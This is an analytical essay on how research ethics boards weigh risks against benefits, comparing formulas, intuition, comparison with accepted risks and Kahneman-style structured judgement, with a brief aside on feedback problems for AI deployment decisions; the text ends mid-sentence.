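Steel answers the objection that adding up everyone's gains and losses amounts to utilitarianism, the view that only the total amount of good and harm matters. He argues that a person can add up harms and benefits to answer one part of an ethical question without thinking that nothing else counts. He keeps the other usual requirements, such as informed consent, and a separate ceiling on the net risk to any individual, which no amount of social value can override. He would therefore forbid a study that was certain to kill one volunteer and save ten thousand people, which a utilitarian would accept because its ratio of harm to benefit is only 0.0001.

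This seems right, but much then depends on the ceiling, and Steel has no formula for it. He accepts that it lacks a clear theoretical basis and that reviewers may have to find it by comparing research with other risky activities, although he rejects intuition as a way of judging proportionality itself.

It may also seem that almost any study would pass. Steel says that research on a rare disease might not, nor might a project to improve care within a single health system, because each may help only a handful of people. But he accepts that sound research on a widespread disease will nearly always meet the standard, because the patients who might benefit so greatly outnumber the participants. He doesn't regard this as a defect. The world's population has roughly doubled since the *Belmont Report*, and with it the number of people whom research can help. He suggests that if the standard weren't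 easy to meet now, it would have been nearly impossible to meet then.

That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a proper test must reject a fair number of studies, but it is less reassuring for a board that hoped the ratio would help with hard cases. If the pandemic study had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the ratio would be 0.000003, and no plausible correction to the figures would change the verdict. If the chance was 1 in 3 billion, the ratio would be 9 and the study would fail, but no reviewer could tell that chance from 1 in 300 million. The formula therefore gives a clear answer mainly when the benefits are so large that few people would have doubted the answer anyway. It would still have been useful in this dispute, because the critics did doubt the answer, and the arithmetic shows how pessimistic they had to be to reject the study.

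### Putting different harms on one scale

Steel's example is unusually simple because the harm and the benefit are both measured in deaths. When they are of different kinds, a formula has to put them on a common scale. The standard approach is expected utility, in which someone gives every possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Steel's ratio is calculated in the same way but includes only health outcomes.

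On average, the 100 subjects in Rajczi's lung cancer example lose a total of about 0.8 days of life, and half a patient gets slight relief from nausea. Suppose the relief lasts 60 days. If slightly less nausea makes a day 2% better, the benefit is worth 0.5 × 60 × 0.02 = 0.6 healthy days. The ratio of risk to benefit is then 1.33, and the study fails. If it makes a day 3% better, the benefit is worth 0.9 days, the ratio is 0.89, and the study passes.

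The formula can't settle whether the study's benefits outweigh its risks, but it shows that the answer depends on how much better a day with less nausea is. That question is narrower than whether the risks are reasonable, and patients with nausea could help to answer it, though few could say confidently whether such a day is 2% or 3% better.

Multi-criteria methods allow for more kinds of outcome, each with its own weight. Bernabe and colleagues illustrate this with the following figures for two psychiatric drugs, where a higher score is better.

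| Item | New drug | Standard drug | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave adverse effects | 50 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Secondary psychological problems | 40 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Suicidal ideation | 90 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Safety with younger patients | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Dosage | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Administration | 100 | 50 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted total** | **276** | **296** | |

The standard drug wins by 20 points. Suppose another committee member thinks that secondary psychological problems are usually treatable and lowers their weight from 1.0 to 0.4. The totals become 252 for the new drug and 248 for the standard one, so the new drug wins. The two members agree on every score, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. The verdict changes when that weight falls below 0.5, which would be more useful for the committee to know than either total.

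Even with equal weights, the choice depends on how the committee has divided up the list. The standard drug wins by only 440 to 430. If the committee split "administration" into two items, such as how patients take the drug and how often, and scored both the same way, the new drug would win.

This looks inconsistent with Dawes's finding that crude weights work almost as well as ideal ones, but he notes that the finding seems to hold as long as the facts in the formula aren't negatively correlated. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores, so most reasonable formulas rank students in a similar order. The two drugs involve a trade-off, because the new one is much better on suicidal ideation but much worse on secondary problems.

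How closely two formulas agree depends on the correlation between the facts they combine. Suppose two facts are measured on the same scale, and one formula counts the first fact double while another counts the second double. If the correlation between the facts is *r*, the correlation between the formulas' results is (4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*). With unrelated facts this is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. It rises to 0.93 when *r* is 0.5 and falls to 0.50 when *r* is −0.5. When *r* is −0.8 it is zero, so knowing one formula's results would not help a reviewer predict the other's.

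Risk-benefit reviews often resemble the drug example more than the admissions data. Once researchers have removed every unnecessary risk, any further cut in risk will usually reduce the benefits too. Dawes's results are therefore least reassuring when a board has to weigh risks against benefits.

### Formulas in the review of animal research

Committees that review animal experiments have had more encouragement to use formulas than IRBs have. A 2010 European Union directive requires them to assess whether the expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals. *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* (2025) describes the two main ways to do this. Under the "metric model", a committee defines measurable criteria, gives each a weight, and follows a fixed procedure or even an algorithm to compare harms with benefits. Under the "discourse model", members discuss the project without set criteria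 and usually decide by majority vote.

The discourse model is more common, although it leads to inconsistent decisions within and between committees. Committees seldom use the metric model, which people consider too technical and too rigid for unusual research. It is also unclear who would be accountable for a decision produced by an algorithm. Austria has fixed the criteria by law, in an ordinance meant to make the analysis more objective (listed by Ecolex as the *Vivisection Criteria Ordinance*, 2015). But only 6 of the 30 European countries studied had issued guidance on how to carry out the analysis.

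As a compromise, *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* proposes a "compound model" that keeps the discussion but has the committee work through standard criteria in a set order. Members first rate the knowledge a project is likely to produce as low, intermediate or high, because a project that produces no knowledge can't justify any harm. They then assess the harm, followed by the practical benefits. The model is based on existing guidance documents and methods, not on a comparison of real committees' decisions.

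The directive also counts harm differently from Steel. It classifies a project by the animal that suffers most, and the compound model treats the number of animals as a secondary factor. Steel adds up the harm to all participants and protects the worst-off one with a separate ceiling. Suppose researchers can cause either severe pain to 5 animals or mild pain to 200. Under the European approach, they should choose the 200. A formula that added up the pain would favour the 5 if it scored severe pain at less than 40 times mild pain, and whoever wrote the formula would have to choose that ratio.

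## The argument that intuition cannot be fully removed

A formula for weighing risks against benefits needs some numbers that cannot come from data, such as how many cases of mild pain are as bad as one case of severe pain, so somebody has to choose them. Resnik thinks institutional review boards (IRBs) will always face such choices. In 2016 he argued that IRBs can rely on intuition less than they do, but that practical and philosophical limits prevent them from giving it up.

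His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A board must decide whether a study's risks are acceptable in relation to its expected benefits.
2. Members often decide this by intuition.
3. Data and explicit reasoning could replace some of that intuition, but data are often missing and members have little time.
4. Even with perfect data and unlimited time, a board would have to defend a moral belief about which risks are worth running.
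5. Any defence of a moral belief relies on intuition somewhere.
6. Boards can therefore reduce their reliance on intuition but cannot end it.

Critics of intuitive review say that it is unreliable and biased, and that outsiders can't see how it works. Resnik takes these objections seriously, but replies that a decision can involve intuition without being hopelessly subjective, because boards can improve their intuitive judgements.

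### Shortages of data and time

Rajczi uses radiation to illustrate what a board would need to know. In 2001, about 150 of the 950 protocols at the National Institutes of Health involved it. Small doses may slightly raise a person's lifetime chance of cancer, but Rajczi notes that nobody has established by how much. Some people think low doses have no effect, and a few think they are beneficial.

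Benefits are usually harder to estimate than harms, because the main benefit of a study is knowledge. A board would have to judge how likely each possible result is, and then how likely that result is to combine with other knowledge to produce a useful treatment. Some of that knowledge may come from unfinished experiments. Rajczi doubts that even specialists could put numbers on these probabilities. Deferring to the scientific committee that recommended the study for funding wouldn't solve the problem, because a committee can think highly of a study without estimating how large its benefit might be.

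The shortage is worst for new treatments. In a survey by Baugh and colleagues, two-thirds of IRB chairs found early trials harder to analyse than later ones.

Resnik illustrates the workload problem with an imagined board that reviews 10 new protocols, 10 renewals, 6 amendments and 6 reports of problems each month. If it met once for three hours, it would have less than six minutes for each item. A second board would halve the workload, but that would still leave only about eleven minutes per item, which is little time to consider a new drug.

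More money and better research can ease these limits, and a board can handle a missing figure without guessing. Suppose 300 people have taken a drug and none has had a serious reaction. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is about 3 in 300, or 1 in 100. A board could decide always to use this upper figure when the evidence is thin. The policy might be too cautious, but members would not need a new hunch about each drug. They would still have to judge once how cautious to be, because data on reactions can't determine that.

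### Where the reasons run out

Suppose a board knew that exactly 30 of the 100 volunteers in the spinal-fluid study would get a bad headache, and knew what the researchers would learn. One member still thinks the risk is too high, because the volunteers gain nothing from the study. A colleague asks why that matters if future patients gain a great deal. The member answers that harming one person is worse than failing to help another, and the colleague asks why again. Before long the member will run out of reasons or start repeating earlier ones.

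Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that, for foundationalists, every justified belief either is foundational or derives from beliefs that are. A foundational belief is justified without being inferred from anything else. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another and that none of them is foundational.

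Resnik's argument doesn't require choosing between foundationalism and coherentism. If foundationalists are right, the member's reasons end in a moral belief that rests on no further argument, which is an intuition. If coherentists are right, the web of beliefs includes intuitions about particular cases, and a principle that conflicts with too many of them becomes less credible. He sets aside philosophers who deny that anyone can have moral knowledge, but their view is unlikely to provide a firmer basis for a formula.

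Resnik discusses the Nazi hypothermia experiments, in which researchers exposed concentration camp prisoners to extreme cold. The lack of consent was a serious wrong, but he points out that one might find such experiments morally questionable even with willing volunteers. Anyone who shares that reaction has a reason to doubt Rajczi's test, which would allow the experiments if some competent, informed person would agree to take part. A defender of the test could add an exception or decide that the reaction is a mistake, but either way an intuition about a case has helped to test a principle.

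Ethics committees seem to do something similar. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, observed English committees on eight occasions as they considered 17 applications, and interviewed 12 reviewers. One reviewer said that taking blood makes a baby scream and distresses the parent, so the committee has to ask how many samples are reasonable. Everyone agrees that researchers should avoid harming babies, but that principle doesn't determine how many samples to allow.

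In Morton's notes and interviews, themes about the particular case, such as imagining a participant's experience or deciding whether to trust the researcher, came up 103 times. Principles and procedure came up 59 times, and only nine of those referred specifically to ethical requirements such as autonomy. Morton calls the process "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

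This is decent evidence that reviewers use intuition, but weaker evidence that they reach anything like an equilibrium. None of them described their work that way. Morton applied the idea after coding the material, and it would fit almost any conversation that moved between rules and details.

Resnik's philosophical argument is convincing, but it may prove less than it seems, because "intuition" has two meanings. He notes that philosophers usually mean a belief and psychologists a judgement, and he accepts both uses. The chain of reasons ends in a belief not derived from another. Such a belief can be stable, considered and easy to state, for example that it takes a good reason to hurt somebody. Critics of IRBs mostly worry about quick verdicts on whole studies, like the member's feeling that two punctures in a week are too many. Those verdicts may be avoidable even though the chain of reasons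 has to end somewhere.

### Resnik's three remedies

Resnik suggests that boards use empirical data to estimate how likely the harms and benefits are. *Standards of Evidence for Institutional Review Board Decision-Making* (Resnik, 2020) later added the demand for clear and convincing evidence.

He also recommends systems for classifying harms and benefits, and the seven-level scale of harms is one example. A classification doesn't remove intuition, since somebody has to decide that a torn ligament is worse than a simple fracture, but the same decision then applies to every study.

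His last remedy is moral reasoning about whether the risks are acceptable. The member who objects to two punctures could be asked which principle is at stake and whether it would also rule out a study with two biopsies. If the member would approve the biopsies, either the studies differ in a relevant way or one of the judgements is wrong.

These are sensible proposals, and a board that adopted all of them would probably make better decisions. But the first two mostly help it describe the risks. It would still have only moral reasoning for weighing those risks against the knowledge to be gained, and two careful boards could reach opposite verdicts.

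### Risks and benefits with no common measure

In 1995 Martin and colleagues described the risks and benefits of research as incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A headache and a finding about dementia, for example, are different kinds of thing. They also affect different people, so nobody experiences both and can report which mattered more.

Rajczi's lung cancer example shows why the idea is attractive. Someone may be unable to say whether the small chance of relieving 5,000 patients' nausea is worth the risk to the subjects. If the two were equal in value, a little more relief would make the risk worth taking. But a person who was unsure about 5,000 patients would probably be just as unsure about 5,500. The benefit therefore seems to be neither better than the risk, nor worse, nor equal to it.

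This doesn't quite prove that a common measure is missing. People might have a rate at which they would trade days of life for relief from nausea but know it only vaguely, which would feel much the same to them as having no rate.

Incommensurability is as much of a problem for intuition as for formulas. A board that approves or refuses the study by intuition has still judged whether the possible relief is worth the risk. If relief and risk have no common measure, the board can't be detecting one by intuition.

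The lack of a common measure would matter most for precise limits. Steel's rule that the ratio of harm to benefit must not exceed 1 makes little sense if nobody can measure both on one scale. Reviewers could still judge lopsided cases, since nobody needs a unit of value to see that a cure for dementia is worth a bruise. Steel accepts that comparing harms and benefits to different groups is difficult, but observes that people routinely do it when they assess public policy. A health service makes such a comparison when it pays for one treatment and not another, whether or not it publishes its calculations.

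### Whether "minimal risk" is a moral term

Some ethicists see intuition even in the federal definition of minimal risk, which sounds factual because it refers to daily life. Calling a risk "minimal" amounts to calling it acceptably low, which is a moral judgement. A board could know exactly how often children die on car trips and still wonder whether researchers may expose a child to the same danger.

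On this view, no list of everyday risks can define "minimal risk", because people can always ask whether the risks on the list are themselves acceptable. A risk would count as minimal if well-informed, unbiased people would judge it acceptably low after reflection. Boards should therefore discuss such risks carefully, using data where they can, and expect to rely on reflective intuition in the end.

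*A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* takes the opposite position. It argues that people often have to take some risk for a valuable social cause without benefiting themselves, and that the risks of daily life are a reasonable guide to how much. That level fairly balances personal safety with the freedom to lead a meaningful life. Routine medical examinations are a poorer guide because children have them for their own benefit.

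The critics are right that "minimal" is a moral term, but that doesn't mean each board has to make the moral judgement again for each study. If the defence of using daily risks as the standard succeeds, the moral question is settled before a board opens the protocol, and members can then compare the study's rate of injury with the rate in daily life. If it fails, some other argument might support a different fixed standard.

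Discussion has problems too. Shah's chairs disagreed about the drug that might kill a child even though they knew the probability, and it isn't clear how discussion would help two boards that were split in the same way. Discussion also has to end in a decision, usually a vote, which can reflect members' first impressions as easily as their reconsidered views. Coleman, in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research*, argues that IRBs assess risks much as common-law juries deliberate, and that the process has considerable flaws in both settings.

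### Steel's case against brute intuition

Steel considers a board that gives up on explaining how benefits justify risks. Instead, it finds reasonable, morally sensitive people, gives them the relevant information and asks for a verdict. He has several objections to this.

If two such people disagree, nobody can explain why one of them is right. It is also hard to ensure that they judge in the same way. Worse, nobody can show that they decided for good reasons rather than corrupt or irrelevant ones. Morton's reviewers, for instance, relied partly on whether they trusted the researcher. That trust may help predict how carefully the researcher will treat participants, but it might also come from the researcher's accent or famous university, and the reviewer might not know which.

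Steel's other main objection concerns very small probabilities and very large populations. In everyday life, people can safely treat a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 10 trillion chance as zero, but the difference matters for an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous and might start a pandemic. If such a pandemic killed 15 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would mean 1,500 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 trillion chance would mean 0.0000015. Both chances feel tiny, and Steel doubts that even experienced research ethicists have reliable intuitions about hundredths of a percent.

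This is a strong argument against combining such numbers by intuition, but it helps less with estimating them. Someone still has to judge whether the chance of a pandemic is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 trillion, and for a new experiment that estimate may come from the same unreliable intuitions. Multiplying it correctly by 15 million won't make it more accurate. But if the board writes the estimate down, a virologist can correct it.

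Much ethics review also involves more ordinary numbers. A neurologist who has seen hundreds of lumbar punctures may have good intuitions about a 1 in 10 chance of a headache, and Steel's examples don't show otherwise. But his complaint that nobody can check the reasons behind an intuition applies to the neurologist too.

### An ideal arbiter

Rid and Wendler offer a test that falls between a formula and a bare verdict. Reviewers imagine an arbiter who is fully informed and impartial, considers everyone's claims fairly and treats like cases alike. The study's social value justifies its risks if this arbiter would endorse the study, but not if the arbiter would oppose it or be indifferent.

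For the spinal-fluid study, a reviewer would have to set aside a friendship with the investigator and any special interest in dementia. They would also have to ask whether society elsewhere accepts similar burdens on some people for the good of others. Steel agrees that the test excludes biased or unfair reasoning and that it encourages useful comparisons with other areas of policy.

Steel objects that the test doesn't reveal how the arbiter decides. An ideal arbiter presumably gets the right answer, but a real reviewer has no way to find out what that answer is. Two members who disagree about the second puncture can each imagine an arbiter who agrees with them. Steel suggests that the most charitable reading of the test is as an aid to the imagination, which helps reviewers refine their intuitions but doesn't explain what makes a risk proportionate.

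That seems a fair assessment. The test might still help a board catch some bad decisions, such as those that are lenient towards a well-liked colleague, and the board could use it without any data or training. It can't settle a disagreement between people who are already being fair.

### Comparison with accepted risks

Boards can also compare research with risky activities that people already accept. This still relies on intuition, because somebody has to judge whether the other activity is acceptable, but the intuition is about something more familiar than a clinical trial.

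The philosopher Alex John London proposes that the net risks of research should not exceed those that society permits in activities with a similar structure. The people who take the risks should do so for the benefit of others, for example, and there should be public oversight. He mentions firefighters and paramedics. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks* (2009), find these comparisons imperfect, since a firefighter actively faces danger while a research volunteer submits to what a professional does. (This is Franklin Miller, who developed the net risks test with Wendler.)

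They suggest that living organ donors who are unrelated to the recipient are a closer comparison. Like a research volunteer, such a donor accepts a medical procedure for someone else's benefit and depends on experts to explain its risks and perform it safely. The risk of dying in the operation is roughly 0.03% to 0.5%, depending partly on the organ. If research could be equally dangerous, boards could approve much more of it than most do now. The estimated risk of death in Steel's COVID-19 example was a twelfth of the lowest figure for donors.

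Miller and Joffe then test the comparison with an imaginary study. Healthy volunteers would each give up a kidney or part of a lung or liver so that scientists could learn how to keep organs usable for longer, and the organs would then be thrown away. The operation is the same as in ordinary donation, yet an ethics committee would hesitate to approve the study.

They think the most important difference is certainty. A transplant will very probably help a particular patient a great deal. A single laboratory study might contribute to an improvement in transplants one day, but nobody can say how likely that is. They also worry that serious injuries to volunteers would damage public trust in research, although they don't claim the public's idea of an acceptable risk is correct.

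Even so, Miller and Joffe decline to set a maximum risk. Around 1900, Walter Reed's team in Cuba exposed 33 volunteers, some of them researchers, to yellow fever, which killed an estimated 10% to 60% of the people who caught it. Several fell ill and one of the researchers died. Miller and Joffe think comparable risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency. They conclude there is "no substitute for fallible judgments" about whether risks are reasonable.

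They are also cautious about judging an activity by comparing it with one that society already tolerates. A society may tolerate an activity that it ought to forbid, so a comparison with that activity proves little. Every comparison also depends on a claim that the two activities are alike in the ways that matter.

Steel goes further and argues that the lack of a similar, obviously acceptable activity is a weak argument for forbidding a study. He agrees that a close resemblance to such an activity is a strong argument for allowing one. For example, cycling is obviously acceptable for adults and causes about 1.1 injuries a year per 1,000 cyclists. The rate for basketball is about 1.3. If basketball didn't exist and cycling were the most dangerous sport on record, it would be a mistake to conclude that 1.1 was the highest acceptable rate.

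If hospital infections became slightly more common tomorrow, donating a kidney would be slightly riskier but still permissible. The present risk to donors is therefore below the maximum acceptable risk. A board that treats the present risk as the limit will refuse some acceptable studies, and Steel points out that people may die because the research was not done.

A board could look for an activity that is only just acceptable, but people will disagree about which activities those are and which similarities matter. London excludes extreme sports because people enjoy them. Steel replies that if enjoyment can make a risk acceptable, a person might be allowed to parachute off a cliff for fun but not to reach an injured climber at the bottom.

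Steel allows boards to use comparisons to find the upper limit on the risk to any one volunteer, but he rejects them as a way to decide whether a study's benefits justify its risks. That decision depends on the size of the harms and benefits to different groups, so a board has to estimate them at least roughly.

His bicycle example suggests a more limited use of comparisons. A board could find the risk to volunteers tolerable if a similar activity is already accepted, and require a further argument for anything riskier. This would let the board clear many studies quickly without assuming that more dangerous ones must be wrong.

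### Intuition in a rule and intuition in a case

Resnik's argument is a serious objection to the claim that a procedure could remove all intuition from ethics review, but few people make that claim. Even Steel leaves some room for intuition in setting the ceiling on individual risk.

The dispute is more often about whether members should weigh each study by intuition, and the argument that intuition can't be fully removed doesn't settle that. Engineers also rely on a few basic assumptions they can't prove, such as that the future will resemble the past, but they still calculate whether a bridge will hold instead of judging by feel.

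Moral intuitions can work in the same way, because they needn't concern particular cases. *Moral Intuition* points out that philosophers also consult their intuitions about general propositions, such as the claim that one ought to bring about the best consequences. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, took the principle that a rational agent must aim at universal happiness as an axiom of his utilitarianism. Brian Tomasik, who quotes him, compares ethics with mathematics, where people accept the axioms and follow the proofs, even to theorems that seem absurd. He thinks pure intuition becomes "fuzzy, capricious, and self-contradictory" beyond the most basic statements of value.

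Suppose a board reviews three studies that would produce equally valuable knowledge. In January it approves one expected to cause 10 severe headaches. In March, with different members present, it refuses one expected to cause 6, and in June it approves one expected to cause 12. No single view about the value of the knowledge can explain all three decisions. If the board had set a limit of 8 headaches at the start of the year, it would have refused the first and third studies and approved the second.

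The board would have chosen the limit of 8 by intuition, and it might be wrong. But the board would have used intuition only once, before it knew who the investigators were, and anyone could read the number and argue for a different one. The March volunteers would also have had the same protection as the January ones. However, a bad limit would distort every decision until somebody changed it, whereas the errors of separate judgements might partly cancel out.

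Nobody can choose a sensible limit without looking at cases, as a coherentist could object, but the board can look at them in advance. It could take twenty old protocols with the names removed, have members judge them, and see which limit fits the judgements they still accept after discussion. Intuitions about cases would then help to set the rule without deciding whether a particular colleague's study is approved.

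Some judgement would remain even then. Members would have to decide which headaches count as severe and whether the knowledge from a new study is as valuable as the knowledge they had in mind. They might also meet a case nobody anticipated, such as a volunteer whose job makes even a mild headache dangerous. If they think the rule gives the wrong answer there, they can write an exception into the rule, so that it also applies to the next volunteer with the same job.

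## Structuring a committee's judgement without replacing it

Even a board that sets its limits in advance has to judge how valuable a new study's findings would be. With structured judgement, the members still make that decision, but they reach an overall verdict only after rating separate questions on the evidence.

### The mediating assessments protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried an early version of this in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' later success poorly, so he had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted success better than the old overall ratings. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

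Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended the idea to major business decisions in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They call their method the mediating assessments protocol. For a company thinking of buying a competitor, it works like this:

1. The decision-makers choose a handful of key questions in advance. If a bad answer to one of them would sink the deal, they take that one first.
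2. Staff write a chapter of evidence on each question and end it with a rating. They base the rating only on that chapter and ignore how important the question is to the whole decision.
3. At the meeting, the directors take the chapters in order. They decide, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept or change each rating. Nobody comments on the deal in general.
4. When every question has a rating, the directors look at all the ratings together, discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

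The last step uses no formula, and Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because they don't allow one factor to change the importance of another. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that a main purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition". People form an impression early, often from very little information, and then interpret ambiguous facts to fit it.

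### A board of three

Suppose three IRB members review a version of the spinal-fluid study in which 40 healthy volunteers have two punctures in a week. The board chose its four questions at the start of the year. An office staffer summarizes the evidence on each question and proposes a rating from 0 (strongly against approval) to 100 (strongly in favour). The members write down their own ratings before anyone speaks.

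| Question | Staff | Neurologist | Statistician | Community member | Agreed after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan limit the harm? | 60 | 75 | 60 | 30 | 65 |
| Would an injured volunteer get good care? | 80 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Can the study answer its question? | 70 | 70 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| How valuable would an answer be? | 75 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 75 |

The members are 45 points apart on harm. The neurologist was assuming a newer type of needle that causes fewer headaches, while the community member had looked up the figures for the older type. The protocol doesn't specify which type to use. They settle on 65, provided the researchers use the newer needle. On the third question, the statistician explains that 40 volunteers are too few to detect the difference the researchers are looking for, and the other two lower their ratings.

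The agreed ratings average 64, so a mechanical rule with a pass mark of 60 would approve the study. But the members can see that good care and a valuable question don't make up for a design that can't produce an answer, so they send the study back. If they had considered the design first, as a make-or-break question, they could have reached that decision in a few minutes. In an ordinary meeting, the neurologist might have opened by recommending approval, and the statistician might have decided it wasn't worth arguing.

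However, the neurologist's own ratings are all between 70 and 85. The study may be good in every respect but one, or the neurologist may have liked it and rated everything accordingly. Putting each question in its own box doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will judge each one independently. Having different people assess different questions would help, but a small board may not have enough people.

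This board is also stricter than the published protocol, in which directors start from the staff's rating. People's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have already seen. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group the same question about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, they expect the answers to differ by about $35,000. If the board's members had seen a staff rating of 70 for the design, they might have found it harder to write 30.

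In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein present a later version of the protocol, from their book *Noise*, that adds an "outside view". Where possible, the decision-makers compare each aspect of a case with similar cases. Board members might ask whether a study is in the riskiest quarter of the volunteer studies they saw last year, which is more definite than asking whether its risk is "high". But if the board has been approving dangerous studies, a new one could look average and still be too dangerous.

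There is little direct evidence that the protocol improves decisions. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it said it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony acknowledged that measuring its effects would take years.

### Measuring noise

A board can measure how much its members' judgements vary without knowing which are right. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe a "noise audit", in which several professionals judge the same realistic cases independently. For each pair of people, the auditor divides the difference between their answers by the average of the two. If one person values a claim at $600 and another at $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the noise index for that pair is 50%. The index for a case is the average over all the pairs.

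The researchers ran such audits at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the actual differences were 48% and 60%. Experience didn't seem to help, since people with at least five years in the job differed by 46% and 62%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports similar figures from an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim.

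An IRB would have to choose carefully what to measure, because the index doesn't suit ratings out of 100. A ten-point gap would count as 67% noise between 10 and 20 but only 12% between 80 and 90. The index works better for a quantity such as the number of volunteers in 100 who will have a severe headache.

Suppose the three members privately estimate 10, 20 and 30. The pairs differ by 67%, 40% and 100%, so the index is 69%. They then read the same summary of published data and, still without talking, answer 12, 15 and 18, which lowers the index to 27%. If the true number is 15, their average error also falls, from about 8 headaches to 2. But if the summary omitted the worst studies and the true number is 30, their average error rises from 10 to 15, even though they agree more closely.

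The office would also need to collect the estimates before any discussion. If three people settle on a number together, their estimates will show no noise, even if another board would have settled on twice that number.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition was impressive, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular patterns that are good clues to what will happen, and an expert who has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those patterns.

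Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In one of the cited studies, nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock-pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition, however long they practise.

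Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition feels much like a sound one. The same person can have good intuitions about one task and poor intuitions about a closely related task. A neurologist hears within days which patients had headaches after a lumbar puncture, but gets no such feedback on whether a finding about dementia was worth the headaches.

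The board gets weak feedback on its decisions as a whole. Coleman notes that federal audits are infrequent and tend to check documents, and that most decisions receive serious scrutiny only after someone has been badly hurt. Suppose a board approves 50 studies a year and believes that each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a death. If it is right, the chance of seeing no deaths that year is about 90%. If the true risk is five times as high, the chance is still about 60%, so a year without deaths is very weak evidence that the board judged the risk correctly.

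The feedback that review boards do get is lopsided. Coleman suspects that investigators complain more when a board rejects or changes their study than when an inconsistency works in their favour. Members could gradually become more lenient as a result. Boards also don't usually learn what would have happened if a study they refused had gone ahead.

AI deployment bodies are in a similar and in some ways worse position. Engineers find out within minutes whether a model has fixed a bug, and a company may learn within days of a release that users have got around a safeguard, so intuitions about such things could become quite good. But if nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have been no help, or nobody may have tried. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so even correct lessons can go out of date. The 16 Anthropic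 employees who judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher knew the job well, but they had probably had few chances to compare such forecasts with what happened.

Kahneman and Klein both like the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. The facilitator then goes round the table, starting with the leader. People seem to think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and it is easier to raise a doubt when the boss has just raised one. A safety committee could do this before a release with very little time or effort. It would help the committee list dangers, but not decide which were likely.

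### Structured and unstructured interviews

The best-known evidence for structured judgement comes from hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers. Employers only see how well the people they hired perform, which can make interviews look less accurate than they are. Researchers therefore adjust the correlations between interview scores and job performance upwards, but Sackett (2021) argued that they had often adjusted too much.

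Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* compares Sackett's figures with those of a well-known 1998 review. The correlation with job performance falls from 0.51 in the older review to 0.42 in Sackett's for structured interviews, and from 0.38 to 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews still had the highest correlation of all the selection methods Sackett compared. But their validity varies across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.19 around the 0.42. If the results are normally distributed, roughly one structured interview in ten predicts performance no better than the average unstructured one.

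Other statistical corrections produce different estimates. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) re-estimated figures for structured and unstructured interviews from older data, using a different correction and allowing for unpublished studies. Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer's 2016 update of the 1998 review gave both kinds the same figure, 0.58. Another meta-analysis, cited in *The Effect of a Dilemma on the Relationship Between Ability to Identify*, put two common structured formats at only 0.23 and 0.18. Sackett's estimates probably deserve the most weight because they came later and directly addressed overcorrection. Still, the advantage of structure depends on a statistical correction that specialists dispute.

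Structured interviews also differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so any advantage they have might come from asking everyone the same questions rather than from delaying the overall verdict. Kahneman's army study is more directly relevant, but it covered only one organization and one kind of recruit.

### Violence risk assessment

Psychologists who assess patients' and prisoners' risk of violence have compared structured judgement with formulas more directly. Under structured professional judgement, an evaluator rates a set list of risk factors and then decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The HCR-20, a widely used example, has 20 factors, including past violence and substance use problems. The evaluator doesn't have to add up the ratings and may decide that one factor matters more than all the others. With an actuarial scale, the evaluator adds up points and looks up how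 often people with that total have reoffended.

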